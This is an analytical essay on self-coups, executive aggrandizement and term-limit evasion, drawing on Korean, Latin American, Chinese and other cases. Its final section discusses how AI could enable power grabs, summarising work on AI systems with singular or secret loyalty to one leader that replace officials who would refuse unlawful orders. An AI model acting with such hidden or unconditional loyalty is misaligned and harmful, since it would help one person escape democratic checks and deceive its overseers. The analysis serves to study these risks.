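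Obedience varied from unit to unit. General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside before enough of them gathered to vote. Kwak said he did not obey, and the Constitutional Court accepted his account of the call. Hong Jang-won, the deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians. GIGA found that some soldiers refused orders or deliberately moved slowly, while significant parts of the force complied. Soldiers began leaving the Assembly soon after the vote, hours before Yoon backed down.

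Colonel Cho's case shows how hard it is to tell whether an officer resisted an order out of conscience or calculation. He testified that the purpose of the order to remove legislators was unclear to him, that he asked for the order to be reconsidered, and that he told the units behind his to wait at the bridge. The first team of special prosecutors to investigate him accepted that he had refused, and the defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. A second team indicted him on 19 August 2026. It believes that he cooperated until the legislators had voted and changed his position afterwards, and it has a recording in which he tells a caller, thought to be General Lee, that he will continue the operation.

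If the second team is right, Cho clearly fits the coordination account, since his instructions changed about twenty minutes after the vote made failure likely. If the first team is right, he was stalling from the start, as a commander in the example would when the odds were uncertain. His lawyers say he took the deployment for a surprise counter-terrorism drill. The trial is at an early stage, and the orders alone are consistent with more than one motive.

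### The judgments since

The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and investigators arrested him on 15 January 2025 after his security service had blocked their first attempt. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April. He has since become the defendant in ten criminal cases, and *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) describes each one. A court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection on 19 February 2026. He maintains that his declaration of martial law was a legitimate use of presidential power. Special prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, and its verdict is due on 26 January 2027.

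One of Yoon's prison sentences is already final. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld seven years for obstructing his arrest and for offences connected with the Cabinet meeting, according to Hwang and ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), though KSL gives the term as eight years. In another case, the Seoul High Court found that he had sent drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law, and on 4 December 2026 it cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

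The courts have also punished people who obeyed him. In September 2026 five commanders were sentenced to between nine and 18 years in prison. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, received the longest sentence and Kwak the shortest. The judges found that the five had sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun, the former defence minister, received 30 years and the national police chief 12. Both have appealed.

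Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* counts 56 people charged with insurrection offences, 15 of whom were acquitted at their first trials. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court declared the martial law decree unconstitutional and unlawful. It also narrowed the crime of insurrection by requiring proof that a defendant foresaw the overthrow of the constitutional order and was willing to accept it. On that basis it sent former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction back for a new hearing.

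The long sentences for commanders give their successors a strong reason to refuse such orders. The effect of prosecuting people who partly resisted is less clear. Hong, who said he ignored the instruction to help with arrests, also faces insurrection charges. An officer who expects punishment for any involvement has more reason to refuse the first order, but less reason to turn back after obeying it.

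### The army and its rivals as explanations

Pion-Berlin and colleagues make the strongest comparative case that the army's support matters. Using the Cline Center's coup data, which they partly recoded, they identify 31 self-coup attempts between 1951 and 2021. Under dictatorships, 18 of 21 attempts succeeded, compared with only two of seven in presidential democracies. They then compare nine attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The successes were in Peru, Uruguay and Pakistan, where the army backed the leader. The five attempts in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador, Gambia and the United States, where the armed forces did not support the leader, all failed.

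Pion-Berlin and colleagues count two successes in seven self-coups, while Chin and Wright report a success rate above 80 percent for elected leaders. The two figures cover different sets of countries. An elected leader may already run an autocracy, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues deliberately excluded countries where the legislature was a rubber stamp. A president facing independent institutions probably has worse odds, though seven cases are too few to show how much worse.

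Their ninth case, El Salvador, doesn't fit the pattern. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He had the army's backing, but he withdrew his threat to dissolve the legislature after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Yoon also failed, although his senior commanders supported him. Military support therefore looks necessary for a self-coup of this kind but is not sufficient.

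This explanation is also incomplete because it doesn't show why armies choose as they do. Grewal argues that weak, apolitical armies tend to obey presidents, while armies with a history of political involvement are readier to refuse, as in Guatemala and Indonesia. His theory fits Tunisia well but does not easily explain Peru, where an army that had governed the country in the 1970s backed Fujimori in 1992 and rejected Castillo in 2022. The two leaders' preparations and prospects differed more than the army's traditions did.

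The other explanations can be set against the four cases:

| | Guatemala 1993 | Tunisia 2021 | Peru 2022 | South Korea 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Failed in a week | Succeeded | Failed in about two hours | Failed in six hours |
| Armed forces | Tolerated it, then withdrew | Obeyed | Refused | Commanders obeyed, some units stalled |
| Political allies | Few in Congress | Had no party | Ministers resigned | 18 of his party's legislators voted against him |
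| Crowds | Joined a broad opposition | Celebrated | Protested after his fall | Obstructed troops |
| Foreign pressure | Strong | Slow and partial | Too late to matter | Muted |
| Years of elected government | 7 | 10 | 21 | 37 |

The opposition could have passed the vote against martial law without defectors from Yoon's party, since it supplied 172 of the 190 votes and only 151 were needed. Defections became decisive eleven days later, because impeachment required 200 votes and the opposition had 192. An earlier impeachment vote had failed when most of his party stayed away. In Peru, Castillo lost office when the votes to remove him rose from 55 to 101, but many of the legislators who switched probably did so because they could see that he had no military support.

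Crowds slowed the soldiers in Seoul and may have allowed the vote to lift martial law to go ahead. GIGA makes the stronger claim that the attempt failed because the opposition and civil society resisted swiftly, and thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded without that resistance. But crowds played no part in the collapse of Castillo's attempt within two hours, and his supporters' later protests, in which about fifty people died, did not restore him. Public support can also help the leader, as it did Saied and Fujimori.

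Foreign pressure mattered most when an attempt lasted long enough for it to take effect. It helped turn Guatemala's business leaders and officers against Serrano in a week. In Gambia, Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his election defeat in December 2016 and left only after neighbouring states had sent troops. Grewal cites reports that American pressure persuaded Brazil's generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022. After Saied's self-coup, by contrast, the United States cut military aid to Tunisia gradually and only by half. South Korea's allies said little, and Yoon's attempt had failed before they could have done much.

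The age of a democracy does not reliably predict whether a self-coup will fail. Guatemala's democracy was younger than Tunisia's but survived, and Uruguay's long democratic tradition did not stop its president from dissolving parliament in 1973. Age may still help indirectly if officers who have served only elected governments expect an attempt to fail.

38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits*, published on a website that analyses Korean affairs, argues that Yoon's failure should make scholars pay more attention to legislatures and less to armies. Legislators and citizens could share information instantly, which made it much harder for him to control what people knew. This is a fair correction to accounts that explain the outcome only by the generals' choice. But Tunisia's legislators also voted against their president, by video link eight months after he seized power, and soldiers still held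 their building. A vote can change what officers expect only if they have not already decided who will win.

### Orders that people had to carry out

In each of the three failures, the leader depended on particular people who did not do as he asked. Serrano needed officials to organise his election and soldiers to keep the courts closed. Castillo needed a police chief to shut Congress, and his own escort detained him the same day. Yoon needed officers to break down a door before the 151st legislator arrived and completed a majority.

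Some of these people acted from principle, some from fear of prison, and some probably because they saw others hesitate. Their motives mattered less than their position, since the leader could not do their work himself or replace them in time. Those attempts failed because closing a parliament required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or delay. Leaders would depend less on that cooperation if AI systems could do the work.

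## Entrenchment by legal steps and inside autocracies

A leader who controls the legislature doesn't need to close it, because he can have it replace judges, redraw electoral districts and let him run again. Officials who carry out these laws have no unlawful order to refuse. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this executive aggrandizement. The changes come through legislation, referendums, constituent assemblies or friendly courts, and the leader can present each one as what voters want. The leader stays in office and often no single date marks the change, so the process doesn't appear in leader-exit data or lists of coups.

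Bermeo thought this method was replacing the self-coup. She counted five self-coups by elected leaders in the 1990s but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Chin and Wright list about 15 in the decade before December 2024, so the spread of the legal method has not displaced the self-coup.

### Venezuela and El Salvador

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998. His opponents controlled Congress, and the 1961 constitution made presidents wait ten years after a five-year term before serving again. He called a referendum on electing a constituent assembly. The constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court let the vote go ahead. His supporters won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats in July 1999. The assembly claimed authority over every other institution, dismissed judges, sidelined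 Congress and wrote a constitution with a six-year presidential term and one immediate re-election. Voters approved it that December with about 72 percent of the vote.

In 2004 the new National Assembly enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 justices to 32 and filled the vacancies with government supporters. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which gave Chávez's allies every seat. In 2007 the government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a television channel that had supported the coup that removed Chávez for two days in April 2002. A new electoral law followed in 2009, and a year later his party won 98 of 165 seats with about 48 percent of the vote. In December 2007 voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that would have removed the presidential term limit. Chávez held a second referendum on the term limit in February 2009 and won with about 55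 percent. He died in office in March 2013, and under Archigos's rules his exit counts as a natural death.

Nayib Bukele of El Salvador moved faster. In February 2020, a year before he had a majority, he entered the legislature with soldiers and then backed down. In February 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two-thirds. On 1 May, its first day, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court. The judges ruled their own dismissal unconstitutional that night, but police escorted their replacements into the building. In August the Assembly passed a law forcing out judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, about a third of the total. In September the new Constitutional Chamber ruled that Bukele could seek an immediate second term, although several articles of the constitution forbade it.

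In March 2022 El Salvador's Assembly declared a state of emergency against the gangs, and in April it introduced long prison terms for media that reproduced gang messages. In June 2023 it cut its size from 84 seats to 60 and adopted a seat-allocation formula that favours large parties. In February 2024 Bukele won about 85 percent of the presidential vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats with roughly 70 percent of the legislative vote.

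The last obstacle was the rule that one legislature had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it, so an election always came in between. In April 2024 the outgoing Assembly voted to let a single legislature do both with a three-quarters majority, and its successor ratified the change in January 2025. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly used the new procedure to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six, abolish the run-off and bring the next presidential election forward from 2029 to 2027. It approved and ratified these changes the same day, by 57 votes to 3.

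In both countries the majority came first because it let the leader choose the judges, and the new judges then removed most of the risk from the leader's other steps. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes a similar start in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. In Bermeo's account, events in Ecuador were close to those in Venezuela. President Rafael Correa persuaded a constituent assembly to force the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government restricted journalists from 2004 and turned to the judges later. After a 2014 law gave the justice minister control over judicial appointments and discipline, more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months.

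The dismissals of 1 May 2021 are the closest thing in these cases to a coup with a specific date. El Salvador's legislature may remove judges, but only for causes set out in law. Most of the other steps followed the required procedure, or one that a new court had approved.

### Why voters let it pass

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) examines sixteen cases and attributes the leaders' success to polarization, control of the legislature, and small steps that divide and disorient the opposition. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* holds that the best predictor of success is a dominant, united ruling party that faces weak or splintered rivals. Venezuela in 2005 and El Salvador in 2021 both fit this description. The description does not explain why voters give such a party its majority or why they renew it.

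Many voters may notice an attack on democracy, dislike it and still put it second. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, express this in a model that places voters and candidates on a scale of policy. A voter's satisfaction with a candidate falls with the square of the distance between them, and falls further by a fixed penalty if the candidate acts undemocratically. When the candidate on the right does so, the voter who is undecided between the two stands at

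midpoint between the candidates + penalty ÷ (2 × distance between the candidates).

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the candidates stand at 0 and 1, and the penalty for attacking democracy is 0.4. Without an attack, everyone above 0.5 votes for the candidate on the right. If that candidate attacks democracy, only voters above 0.7 remain, and the candidate's share falls from 50 percent to 30 percent. If the candidates stand at −1 and 2 instead, the cutoff after an attack is about 0.57, and the candidate loses only seven points. Voters value democracy as much as before, but they would lose more if the other side won.

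Graham and Svolik tested the idea in August and September 2018 on a representative sample of 1,691 Americans. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose age, party, policies and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, for example that a governor of their own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Taking such a position lowered a candidate's vote share by an average of 11.7 percentage points, from 50 to 38.3 percent.

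That would be a heavy defeat in a close race, but the loss was smaller when a Democrat faced a Republican and party loyalty was at stake. In those contests, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, and 54.8 percent still did when their own candidate had, so only about 13 percent of the candidate's supporters switched. An electorate made up entirely of people with centrist policy views would take an estimated 12.9 points from an undemocratic candidate. One made up of the most extreme respondents would take about three, though that figure is imprecise and could be zero. The candidates were invented and had no party defending their conduct, as real candidates would, so actual voters may be even more lenient.

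The respondents judged a single act by a candidate, whereas Chávez and Bukele were already in office and took many steps. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, designed an experiment closer to their situation. He showed 4,234 Americans a fictional governor who shared their party and policies, and described one action by the governor in each of six periods. After each action, respondents said whether they would vote to recall the governor. Some governors committed offences against democracy in order from mildest to worst, and others committed the same offences in reverse order.

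After the first step, 30 percent of respondents voted for a recall if the governor had begun mildly, compared with 52 percent if the governor had begun with the worst offence. By the sixth period the two groups had converged, and only 18 to 19 percent of respondents had never voted for a recall. Yeung considers this result more hopeful than those of the earlier experiments, because most people eventually turned against a governor of their own party.

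His comparison group weakens that reading. Among respondents whose governor made controversial decisions that did not harm democracy, 60 percent also voted for a recall at some point, so the attacks on democracy account for only about 21 percentage points of the total. Respondents also faced no rival from the other party, which removes the trade-off that mattered most in Graham and Svolik's work. The recall vote worked as well in the sixth period as in the first, whereas real leaders use early steps to make later votes less dangerous to them. Salvadorans who turned against Bukele after 2021, for example, already faced a constitutional court chosen by his party.

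Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, centre their model on this loss of control. They ask how a catastrophe can come about by steps when the people who will suffer from it could have stopped it early on. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each step takes 20 percentage points off the chance that a majority could remove the president if it wanted to. In any term there is a 20 percent chance that he proves a disaster, in which case voters lose 30 if they cannot remove him. The expected loss per term is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 after one step, 2.4 after two, and 6 after five, when voters can no longer remove him. Voters keep him as long as his advantage over the challenger exceeds that loss.

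| President's advantage over the challenger | What voters do | What the president does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Keep him even after five steps | Takes all five |
| 3 | Keep him after two, vote against him after a third | Stops at two, if the risk of defeat deters him |
| −5 | Vote against him whatever he does | Takes as many as he can before the election |

In a working paper, Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safe when voters find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive, and that to keep it safe, voters must let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office. They use "populism" for cases where voters knowingly consent because they admire the incumbent, and "polarization" for cases where voters oppose him regardless, so that only further steps can keep him in power.

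Voters in this account know what the leader is doing, whereas the stealth account holds that leaders succeed by hiding it. El Salvador seems to be a case of the admired president. By official figures, its homicide rate fell from among the highest in the world to among the lowest in the Americas, and voters who re-elected Bukele in 2024 knew that he had replaced the judges. Yeung's results partly support the stealth account, since resistance to the same offences was slower when the mild ones came first. Both mechanisms probably operate. Admiring voters' consent explains the landslides, and uncertainty about a leader's intentions explains why his opponents act late.

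Attempts at entrenchment can also fail. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived such attempts with similar ones that did not, and finds that the survivors owed much to the incumbent's policy blunders and miscalculations. This is a reason to doubt that voters' commitment to democracy alone made the difference.

### A dictator and his allies

In an autocracy, the people who can remove the ruler are mostly his allies, such as party leaders, generals and security chiefs. They share power with him under an understanding that no court will enforce. Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, models a dictator who can use his position to take more power than the understanding allows, and whose allies can deter him only by threatening a coup. As his power grows, a coup becomes less likely to succeed. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested"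 while the threat still restrains the ruler and "established" once it no longer does.

Allies can seldom be sure that a small encroachment has taken place, and a revolt is a drastic response to one. A minister's arrest may be a purge or an honest corruption case. In an invented example of this uncertainty, the allies receive 100 if the dictator keeps to the understanding, 40 if he becomes unconstrained, and nothing if they revolt and fail. A successful revolt restores the 100.

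| After step | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected value of revolt | Allies' belief that he is seizing power | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 | 20% | 88 |
| 2 | 65% | 65 | 50% | 70 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 80% | 52 |
| 4 | 35% | 35 | 100% | 40 |

The value of waiting is 100 minus 60 times the allies' belief, because they lose 60 if their suspicion is right. Waiting is the better choice in every row. If the allies had known the dictator's intentions from the start, waiting would have been worth only 40 and they would have revolted after any of the first three steps. They become certain only after the fourth, when a revolt is no longer worth the risk and the dictator can act openly.

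Boix and Svolik (2009) explain why some dictators nevertheless keep politburos, governing councils and legislatures with real rules. Regular meetings let the allies see what the ruler is doing, so they start fewer revolts by mistake and detect genuine encroachments sooner. In the example, if such meetings had raised the allies' belief after the second step from 50 to 70 percent, waiting would have been worth 58 and revolt 65. But these institutions depend on the allies' threat of revolt, and Boix and Svolik find that rulers abandon them when the balance of power within the coalition shifts sharply.

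The table also treats the allies as one person, but each would rather gain from someone else's revolt than lead one, like the commanders who stall during a self-coup. A large group of powerful allies may therefore resist less than a small one.

China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both left the presidency after two terms, and Svolik's 2012 book gives contemporary China as an example of regular, institutionalized changes of leader. Xi Jinping became the Communist Party's general secretary in November 2012 and president in March 2013.

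Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign soon reached people who had seemed untouchable, including Zhou Yongkang, the former head of the security apparatus, and two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In 2015 and 2016 Xi broke up the army's old departments and regional commands and put the bodies that replaced them more directly under the commission, which he chairs. The party named him its "core" leader in October 2016. In July 2017 it removed Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member whom many observers considered a possible successor, and that autumn's party congress promoted nobody of the right age to replace Xi in 2022.

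Each of these steps had an innocent explanation. Corruption among officials and officers was widespread, and the army's structure was out of date. Allies who suspected a bid for lasting power had good reason to wait, as in the first rows of the table. The party took the last step openly in late February 2018, when it published a package of constitutional amendments with the removal of the term limit in the middle. The National People's Congress approved the package on 11 March, with 2,958 of 2,964 ballots in favour, two against, three abstentions and one invalid (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020, *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*). Xi took a third term as party leader in October 2022 and as president the following March.

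The amendment added little to Xi's formal authority. His power comes from his party and military posts, which had no written term limit, only a custom of handing over. Removing the limit on the presidency showed everyone that he did not intend to follow that custom. Svolik's model fits this order of events, in which Xi gained power quietly and made it public once resistance was hopeless.

The fit with Svolik's model is not proof, because nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi's colleagues believed at each stage. Some may have stayed quiet because they wanted a stronger leader to discipline a corrupt party, not because they were afraid. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission who had risen under Xi. A ruler who can purge his own appointees without provoking a revolt looks established in Svolik's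 sense, but Xi may have purged them because he still feared a revolt. Archigos would record his rule as one unbroken spell from 2012, with no sign of the removal of presidential term limits in March 2018.

### How often leaders evade term limits

Versteeg and colleagues compiled the first global survey of presidents' attempts to evade term limits that includes failed attempts. They identified 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's final permitted term was due to expire, and used news reports and scholarship to find out what the president did each time. They found 60 attempts at evasion, about two-thirds of which succeeded.

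| Method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Installing a placeholder president | 6 | 33% |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 100% |
| All methods | 60 | 67% |

Versteeg and colleagues report that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their terms tried, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. Sixty out of 234 is about a quarter, so the one-third figure presumably leaves out presidents who lost office before their terms expired. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president rather than the incumbent.

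All three attempts to rule through a figurehead in Zhu Qi's data on autocoups succeeded, but the data omitted failed attempts. Versteeg and colleagues help correct this by including failures, which they found in four of six attempts. A similar case has since occurred in Ecuador. Correa's party abolished term limits in December 2015, effective after the 2017 election, which his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, won. Moreno then broke with him and restored the limit by referendum in February 2018.

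Versteeg and colleagues still miss some failures because they count a proposal that never became formal as an attempt only if the president took concrete steps and the proposal caused public unrest. They include Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who withdrew his support for an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament, but not Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who admitted that he had wanted to stay in office but never tried because he knew he would fail. As with self-coups, a success rate based on visible attempts overstates a typical president's chances.

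According to Versteeg and colleagues, none of the 60 simply ignored the constitution. They attribute this to how clear term limits are. A government can jail its critics and still claim to respect free speech, but anyone can see when a president exceeds a two-term limit. Niger is a difficult case for their claim because Mamadou Tandja dissolved the constitutional court, but he presumably fits their category because he held a referendum on a new constitution.

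Courts rarely protected term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only one to stop an attempt, blocking a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Courts contributed to about 30 percent of the successful attempts. Most failed attempts were defeated by popular resistance, especially attempts to amend the constitution, because a public vote in parliament gives parties, unions, churches and students a date to organise around. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature.

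Later events have qualified the finding about courts. In February 2024 President Macky Sall of Senegal postponed the election for his successor three weeks before the vote. Sall had promised not to run again, but the delay would have kept him in office for most of the year. The Constitutional Council annulled it, and the opposition won the election in March. Other presidents have succeeded in extending their rule. Vladimir Putin's constitutional amendments of 2020 discounted his earlier terms and allow him to stay until 2036. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to win a third term the same year, and soldiers overthrew him eleven months after the election.

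Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, propose term limits that make presidents leave for a time but allow them to return. They argue that presidents are more likely to obey such limits and that the interval gives other parties a chance to recover. Chile supports their argument, since Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera each left on time and later won a second term. But Venezuela before 1999 and El Salvador before 2021 also had such limits, and neither Chávez nor Bukele waited. Putin left the presidency in 2008 but kept control as prime minister.

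### Lawful and popular extensions

Some extensions are legal and have the support of most voters, so it is fair to ask what is wrong with them. A term limit stops citizens from keeping a president they like. Most parliamentary systems have no term limits, and Angela Merkel was not generally considered entrenched after governing Germany for sixteen years. In Brazil, Fernando Henrique Cardoso obtained an amendment that allowed him one re-election, and he left office on schedule. In Rwanda, according to Versteeg and colleagues, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions for a change that could keep President Paul Kagame in office until 2034, and 98.9 percent approved it in a referendum.

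The usual answer to the argument that a popular president should be allowed to stay is that term limits exist for that case. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe a term limit as a commitment by which a country restricts in advance its own ability to keep a leader it likes. On this view, a president's high approval is no reason to set the limit aside. But a country that may adopt a rule may also change it, so the argument is strongest when the change benefits the person who proposes it. In South Korea, politicians have often suggested replacing the single five-year term, but Versteeg and colleagues found no proposal that would have let the sitting president stay longer than one term.

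Cardoso and Uribe would fail that test along with Chávez and Bukele, because all four benefited from changes made while they were in office. The more important difference is whether voters and rivals could still remove the leader afterwards. Uribe won a second term through an amendment, and when the Constitutional Court refused him a third, he left. Cardoso faced judges, a press and opposition parties that he did not control. In Rwanda, the ruling party had left no opposition able to campaign against the change, so nobody can tell how much of the 98.9 percent vote was support and how much was fear.

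A vote that the leader might lose is good evidence that he is not yet entrenched. Chávez lost such a vote in December 2007 and accepted the result, although he held another referendum fourteen months later, still with the advantages of office. Bukele would probably have won a referendum in 2025, but he did not hold one. His party had already removed the requirement for an election between an amendment's approval and its ratification, so Salvadorans had no opportunity to reject the 2025 amendment.

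Venezuela shows why whether leaders can be removed later matters more than how popular they were when the rules changed. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, was far less popular, and in December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly. The Supreme Tribunal, whose judges Chávez's legislative majorities had appointed, struck down most of what the new Assembly passed. In 2016 the electoral authorities halted a petition for a referendum to recall Maduro. After the presidential election of July 2024, they declared him the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition released tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about twice as many votes as Maduro.

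## Would a sitting leader be the likeliest to seize power with AI?

Nicolás Maduro was able to ignore the tally sheets from Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election because election officials, judges and soldiers kept cooperating with him. In an AI-enabled power grab, AI systems do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many such people. A sitting president could attempt one, but so could the head of a company that builds the systems or a general who commands them.

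A sitting leader may be the likeliest to seize power with AI because self-coups fail when people refuse orders, and AI systems could replace those people. A leader could install the systems openly and under legal authority, whereas a company would have to hide its control over them. In an autocracy, the leader has already removed most of the other obstacles. The argument depends heavily on who decides which orders the systems will refuse, and it is weakest where private companies build the most capable AI.

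### What Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar claim

The most detailed case that AI could enable coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and his coauthors consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and robots that could replace soldiers. They argue that such AI would let a small group or a single person seize power, even in an established democracy. They name leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as likely perpetrators, but do not rank them or give a probability.

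"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three conditions that would make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems in an army or administration openly obey one or a few leaders instead of the law or the institution. The second is secret loyalty, where a system has been trained to secretly serve one person or group while it appears to serve everybody. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else and can use it for political strategy, persuasion or hacking.

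Davidson matched these conditions to perpetrators in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He thought a head of state would normally rely on singular loyalty and exclusive access, because a leader in office has enough political power to demand obedience openly. He thought singular loyalty in the armed forces could be enough on its own. He was less sure that exclusive access would be enough, and thought a president's most obvious use for superior AI advice would be to get loyal systems deployed.

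Davidson also put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, calling the number "very made up". To explain it, he gave about a 40 percent chance that a company executive would decide on something as flagrant as a secret loyalty, and about a 40 percent chance that the plan would then work, which multiplies to 16 percent. He said the total should perhaps be higher, because a president could also attempt a coup. If a president also had a 16 percent chance of attempting a coup and succeeding, independently of the executive, the combined risk would be about 29 percent.

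The 10 percent is therefore a rough guess about all routes together, and the steps Davidson multiplied belong to the company's route. It cannot show that a sitting leader is the most likely to seize power. When he compared leaders and companies directly, he saw considerations on both sides but thought companies faced a much higher technical hurdle.

### Replacing the people who refuse

The earlier example of ten commanders shows the effect of replacing those who refuse. The president needed six of them. He could count on two, two would never obey an unlawful order, and the other six would obey only if they put the chance of success above 80 percent and would openly refuse if they put it below 40 percent.

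Suppose machines loyal only to the president take over some of the units led by wavering officers. The officers who remain estimate the self-coup's chance of success by assuming that each remaining waverer is as likely to obey as not.

| Waverers replaced | Units sure to obey | Waverers who must still obey | Estimated chance of success | What the waverers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 34% | Refuse |
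| 1 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 50% | Stall |
| 2 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 69% | Stall |
| 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 88% | Obey |
| 4 | 6 | None | 100% | Obey |

Three machine-run units out of ten could not close parliament alone, but they are enough because they make success look so likely that the remaining waverers join in. Similarly, Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough if they were loyal to a plotter and the rest were set to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

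The same technology could also make a self-coup impossible. If three of the waverers were replaced by systems that refused unlawful orders, at most five of the ten units would obey, and the president needs six. Replacing soldiers with AI therefore helps a leader seize power only if the systems follow his orders even when those orders are unlawful.

Replacing officers with machines would also remove the ones who stall. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's order to wait, whatever his motive, kept a unit out of South Korea's National Assembly. A machine that simply followed its original order would have kept going.

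Force does not decide the outcome of every attempt, however. Nayib Bukele's use of soldiers in 2020 did not give him control of El Salvador's legislature, and loyal machines could not have given him the two-thirds majority he won in an election a year later.

Forethought's researchers do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because soldiers, officials and the public would press for systems that follow the law. They still worry about systems that are loyal to a single leader. Leaders have an interest in obedient systems, and a war or another emergency could rush them into service with few checks. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. At the time of their report, military AI was built to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping its use lawful. If armies remove the operators,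 they also remove that legal check unless someone builds it into the AI.

### Who sets the terms

AI use is already common in the US government. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. But an official who drafts reports with AI can still refuse an order, so these figures do not show that AI has replaced the people a self-coup would depend on.

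A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is better evidence about control. In early 2026 they were negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in late February either to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to declare the company essential to national security.

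Hegseth chose the designation and formally made it on 3 March under two statutes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. MeriTalk quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic to competing suppliers.

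The courts reached different results under the two statutes. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

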